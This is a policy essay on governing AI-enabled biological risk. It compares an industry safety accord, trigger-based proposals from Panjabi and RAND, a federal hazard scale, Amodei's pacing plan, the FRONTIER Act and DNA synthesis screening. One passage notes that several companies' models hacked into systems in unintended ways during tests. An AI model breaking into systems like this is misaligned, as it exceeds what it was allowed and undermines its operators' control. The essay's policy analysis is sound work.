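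1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the others and makes sure problems are fixed.

The first layer explicitly includes risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, so the accord covers dangers that order 14409 leaves out. It also says that models should not hack into systems in unintended ways. Several signatories had already disclosed that their models did so during tests.

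The outside evaluator may be the most useful part of the accord, because it could provide the independent check that reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 wanted. But under the accord, the evaluator assesses whether a company's controls work, which could mean either repeating the biological tests or confirming that the company followed its own procedures.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) describes several bills that members of Congress have introduced.

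Unlike SB 53, the accord has no casualty figure, and unlike Biden's order, it doesn't describe the kind of help that would make a model dangerous. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, objects that it largely leaves companies to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) illustrates this objection with an example from 2023, when bird flu killed a girl in Cambodia and infected her father. Panjabi's team did not alert the president because it had agreed beforehand to do so only if there was sustained spread between people, and hospital data showed no sign of it. No public American text sets such a trigger for AI and biology.

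## What finding should lead a government to act

Panjabi wants the US government, rather than companies, to decide in advance which findings about AI and biology would make it act, and what it would do about each. Most people who read about a case of misuse, he writes, conclude either that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly accessible or that the safeguards worked and there is nothing to worry about, but neither conclusion helps officials decide what to do next.

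### Panjabi's three warning signs

During the 2023 bird flu scare in Cambodia, the national security adviser asked Panjabi whether to brief President Biden immediately. If the virus had started to spread between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi could advise him to wait because the team had already decided what finding would trigger action and could check for it in data from nearby emergency rooms. Deciding this in advance guarded against both ignoring a real emergency and declaring a false one.

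No agreed finding about AI triggers government action. Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for biological attacks. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a threshold, but says that no action followed because nobody had decided what should happen. He proposes three warning signs, each with its own action.

| Warning sign | Paired action |
|---|---|
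| Someone without advanced training in biology uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models for misuse before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence, or runs one through an automated laboratory | Biological design tools mark their output so that investigators can trace it |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Screening expands at DNA suppliers, at laboratories that take remote orders, and for machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench |

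A chatbot answering a dangerous question is deliberately not on the list. Whoever gets the answer still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and Panjabi thinks AI has not yet removed those barriers. Each of his signs would be evidence that one of those barriers was weakening. If dangerous answers also counted as a sign, officials would soon learn to ignore it, because testers have already got such answers from several leading chatbots.

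The scheme's weakness is that most of the actions would have to come before the warning signs. Without independent evaluators, nobody may notice that a novice has solved an expert's problem. A DNA supplier can't tell that AI designed a sequence it has been asked to make unless the AI's output is marked. In Cambodia, the emergency rooms were collecting data before the alert came. A government that accepts Panjabi's argument should therefore take all three actions now, and it would still have to decide what to do when a sign appeared.

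The signs are also better at detecting novices than experts. Anthropic's five cases could not have shown the first sign, because the users were trained scientists. A team that used AI to replace a rare specialist might show none of the three signs until it ordered DNA.

A worried official could treat the AI Security Institute's reports of novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks with AI as the first sign, and a sceptical one could disagree. A precise numerical trigger would help, but only if the test behind it is good enough. Suppose a law required action once a trial found a statistically significant gain for novices. The laboratory trial with 153 novices would probably have missed a real doubling of the odds of success, in which case the law would not have required officials to act. The law would need to specify how large the trial must be and what happens if the result is inconclusive.

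### Triggers based on tools, models and companies

RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (December 2026) applies the same idea to specialised biological design tools. Under its "if-then" framework, if a tool gains a particular hazardous ability, a particular policy response follows. In an invented example, if a tool could reliably design working toxins, its developer would have to restrict it to vetted users. The framework also includes steps policymakers can take before a tool reaches its threshold. According to the paper, no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools.

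An if-then rule places very little burden on researchers until its condition is met, which is a big advantage in a field where most of the work is beneficial. But somebody has to keep testing the tools, and many of these come from university groups with no safety staff.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would sort models into hazard levels, each with required safeguards. Its examples are the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to models and facilities, but would stay out of content moderation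 and business decisions. Companies that sell AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face penalties if they knowingly hid serious risks.

The comparison with laboratories is imperfect. A biosafety level depends mostly on facts about an organism, such as how it spreads and whether a treatment exists, and those facts change slowly. A model's hazard depends on its user and the other tools available, and can change when somebody connects the model to new software. Six months is enough time to write a scale, but probably not to learn how to place models on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects on similar grounds that the most important requirements in another federal proposal, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet.

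Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more concerned with how fast models improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

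A speed limit would apply even if no test had found a biological danger. It is meant to leave time for tests, which is sensible because uplift trials quickly become outdated. But it doesn't define which test result should stop a release, so it could only supplement a trigger.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that regulation should apply to developers that spend very large sums on AI research, rather than to models trained with a certain amount of computing power. Computing thresholds become outdated quickly because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less training. Many risks also come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its weights and uses unreleased models internally. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened before any release, so a rule that applied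 only from release would have come too late.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, partly follows this approach. It still covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its duties increase with the developer's size. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, a "large" developer has at least $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and includes roughly five companies. They would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to check continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section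 by Section* (2026).

| Design | What sets it off | What it requires | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panjabi's triggers | Evidence that AI is weakening a physical or practical barrier | A different action for each sign | Skilled teams |
| RAND's if-then rules | A hazardous ability in a biological tool | A response matched to that ability | General-purpose chatbots |
| Hazard scale | A model's assigned level | Safeguards for that level, checked by federal examiners | Dangers that nobody has learned to measure |
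| Amodei's plan | Building models at the frontier, especially with AI doing the work | Assessments, outside testing and delays | Dangerous tools that are not at the frontier |
| Company size | Spending and revenue | Reports, audits and outside verification | Small developers and university tools |

The designs mostly have different gaps, so they could work together. Company size works well for deciding who must report and submit to tests, since an accountant can check it, but it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. A capability trigger is better for deciding what happens after the tests. Biological tools need their own rules, because a small group could build a worrying tool on a budget far below any threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

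### Acting before the proof arrives

The main argument for acting early is the precautionary one that a government can later allow a release it delayed, but it can't undo an epidemic. Another reason is that legislatures are slow, as Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Governments have limited time to decide, because recent open-weight models have been only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took about eight months from start to publication. If open models catch up in biology as fast as they have in cyber, a government that waits for such a trial of a new closed model could learn that the model is dangerous only after an equivalent is free to download.

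People who want the government to wait can use this argument too. If a foreign company will release something similar within months, restricting an American model delays the danger only briefly and hinders American researchers. This is a strong objection to permanent restrictions on closed models. It is weaker against temporary ones, provided the government uses the delay. A few months could be enough to warn hospitals, tighten DNA screening or improve the filters on other models.

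The time lag also makes closed models useful as an early warning. If a new closed model did very well in an uplift trial, officials would have a rough idea of what open models might do within the year. They could discuss limits on releasing the weights of such open models before any developer had finished one. A limit in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. Some of the most capable open-weight models come from China, but its government has its own reasons to fear an epidemic.

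Some early actions are also hard to undo. Governments seldom give up emergency powers once they have them, and a research group that breaks up because it can't get the tools it needs may not form again. This is a reason to prefer early measures that are temporary or easy to reverse, such as a short delay, over a standing power to forbid.

### What early action could cost

The most serious downside is lost medical research. Anthropic's broad biology filters have already shown that a precaution against a few attackers can inconvenience many scientists. The summary of Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to how AI can expand the solutions to biosecurity problems as to how it threatens biosecurity.

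Restrictions on AI could lead to more deaths than they prevent. For example, if restrictions caused a three-month delay in a treatment that would save 20,000 lives a year, about 5,000 more people would die. GovAI's central estimates implied about 12,000 extra deaths a year from a hypothetical AI system that greatly helps novices, so restrictions that lasted a year would have to prevent more than two-fifths of those deaths to outweigh the harm from the delay. The treatment in this example is invented, and GovAI's estimates span a very wide range.

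Supporters of early action reply that restrictions can be much narrower. Very little medical research requires help with making a dangerous virus spread more easily, and vetted scientists can use models without the filters. This is a good answer if vetting is quick and open to small laboratories, but it is often slow or closed to them.

Secret evidence creates a different kind of problem. The White House shared an outline of its unpublished testing framework with a handful of technology companies. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking for the terms, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text. Sharing the outline selectively leaves the public uninformed and gives the companies that have seen it an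 advantage over those that have not.

Some secrecy is unavoidable in biology, where the evidence may include an intelligence source or the weak point in a virus experiment. But an agency can protect those details and still publish the threshold, its conclusion and how confident it is. It can also let outside experts with security clearance examine the rest and say publicly whether they agree. If an agency won't do that, Congress has little reason to do more than request further tests in response to its findings.

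Restricting a model also concentrates power, because the company's staff still have it after a ban on release, and the agencies that tested it may too. A government that can block releases could favour a friendly company or punish a critic. Embedding evaluators inside companies gives outsiders a better view of what a company does with an unreleased model, though evaluators who spend years in one company may come to see things its way. Court review of restrictions and automatic expiry dates would help more with abuse by the government.

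The large companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), whose politics are very different, asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

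A rule isn't wrong just because a company would benefit from it, and the tiers in the FRONTIER Act answer part of the objection, since the heaviest duties fall on the five or so richest developers and do little to keep small companies out. The greater danger of capture is in the tests, because if regulators rely on companies to design them, a company can pass by choosing what to measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups therefore asked the Senate in September for binding standards written by the government and mandatory audits by independent organisations.

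The last drawback is harder to measure. Political scientists call it *securitisation* when leaders move an issue out of ordinary debate by describing it as a security threat, so that unusual measures seem justified and anyone who asks for evidence seems irresponsible. The hazard-scale proposal does this slightly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* dismisses people who doubt that the federal government can or should do the job by saying, "They seem to have lost faith that we can do hard things." Some of those people may base their doubts on the evaluations.

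Triggers are a partial remedy, because an official who invokes one has to say which finding set it off. If an agency has good evidence that a group is making a weapon, it is accurate to call this a threat. The label becomes a problem when officials use it instead of naming an actor, identifying a bottleneck and estimating what AI adds.

### Guarding the DNA

Some of the dispute about models would matter less if an attacker could not get the materials. The most practical place to intervene is DNA synthesis, in which companies make physical DNA from sequences that scientists send them. A company can compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible reason for the order. Specialists review suspicious orders, and the company can refuse or report them.

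Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got advice from ChatGPT, an open-weight model or a textbook. It therefore stays useful when open models catch up with restricted ones, which makes it a better long-term policy than restrictions on any one model. It also affects far fewer people, because hardly any chatbot users ever order DNA.

In the United States, screening is still largely voluntary. Many large suppliers screen through an industry consortium. Under a 2024 federal framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and the new version is long overdue. Panjabi reported in October that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January.

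A DNA supplier that screens carefully pays for software and specialists and turns away some customers, which gives careless rivals an advantage. Removing that advantage is a good reason to require screening by law. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends mandatory checks of both customers and sequences. It also recommends extending the customer checks to buyers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, and requiring the machines to block sequences of concern.

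AI is also making the sequence checks harder. A design tool can produce a protein that may act like a known toxin but has a different-looking sequence. A Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* in October 2025 that some AI-redesigned toxins had got past commercial screening software. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the designs the team considered most likely to work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want screening to consider what a sequence would do, not just what it resembles. That is the right aim, but predicting function is an unsolved scientific problem for many sequences.

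Even perfect screening of DNA orders couldn't stop an attack with chemical weapons, explosives, or an organism the attacker already has, such as the anthrax in the 2001 letters. A trained scientist at a respectable institution would pass most customer checks, and a state can make its own DNA. Screening would work best against outsiders with no laboratory connections, who are also the people AI is most likely to turn into a new threat.

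For that group, the expected benefit is large. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected screening and well-protected AI models together to remove most of the added risk. The survey didn't estimate how much of that reduction would come from screening alone, and open-weight models would make the protections on AI models less effective. Still, a screening law is unusual in that it would be worth having even if AI added very little risk, because people tried to make biological weapons long before chatbots.

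### Stronger measures need stronger evidence

Congress may have more room to act in 2027. US legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats will take control of both chambers in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In September, senators were discussing a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

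Overriding state law divides people who otherwise want regulation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it replaced a costly patchwork of state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Either approach could work with good triggers for government action. But replacing California's reporting duties with a vague federal promise of "reasonable steps" would leave officials with less evidence than they have now.

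The draft combines a mild measure with a very strong one, and the same finding shouldn't be enough for both. A request for documents takes some staff time, while a blocked release could cost a company billions of dollars and deprive hospitals of a useful tool. The table gives a suggested level of evidence for each kind of measure.

| Evidence | Measure it could justify | Cost if the danger proves imaginary |
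|---|---|---|
| The developer is one of the few that can build the most capable models | Incident reports, published safety plans and access for government testers | Paperwork and staff time |
| The model does as well as experts on relevant tests, and nobody can rule out serious help to an attacker | Independent trials, filters on dangerous biology, vetted access and better protection of the weights | Refused questions and some lost sales |
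| Good trials find that the model takes novices much further in practical work, or replaces a specialist whom a skilled team could not hire | Limits on who can use the dangerous abilities, and no release of the weights | Slower research and less competition |
| There is trial evidence of this kind, and attackers can reliably get past the safeguards | A temporary block or withdrawal, with published reasons and an end date | Everyone loses the model for months |

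A government can take the measures in the first row without evidence that a model is dangerous, because their purpose is to produce that evidence. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes a little further and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with outside scrutiny increasing as the risk grows. Microsoft's support has some value because the company would have to follow such a rule itself, although a large company can also afford the tests more easily than most.

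Open-weight releases deserve stricter treatment than the table implies. A government can tighten the rules on a closed model after a bad result, but it has to decide about an open one before the weights are released. It would therefore be reasonable to delay the release at the second row while a trial is under way, and to allow it if the trial finds little. The delay should have a fixed length, so that an agency can't prevent a release indefinitely by never finishing its tests.

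Real-world evidence can justify skipping rows in the table. If investigators found a group producing a dangerous agent with a model's help, the government should not wait for a trial to confirm that such help is possible. But it would have to show that the model mattered to the plot and that restricting it would still make a difference. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models used the measure in the last row without any published evidence of this kind.

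All four camps could support the first row. Analysts who define danger by what AI adds need test results to measure that contribution, and those who presume danger need the same results to rule it out. Sceptics have less reason to want more tests of chatbots, but they should be the strongest supporters of DNA screening, because they think materials are among the barriers that actually stop attackers. Critics of a mass-casualty threshold would want incident reporting to start well below 50 deaths and to include suicides and fraud. Those reports could go to ordinary regulators instead of security agencies.

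Precautionary and sceptical analysts first disagree in the second row. A precautionary analyst would require filters as soon as a model passes the tests, while a sceptic would wait to see a novice do something in a laboratory. Both could still agree in advance on the same trial and pass mark. The sceptic would expect the novices to fail, but would have to accept limits on release if they succeeded.
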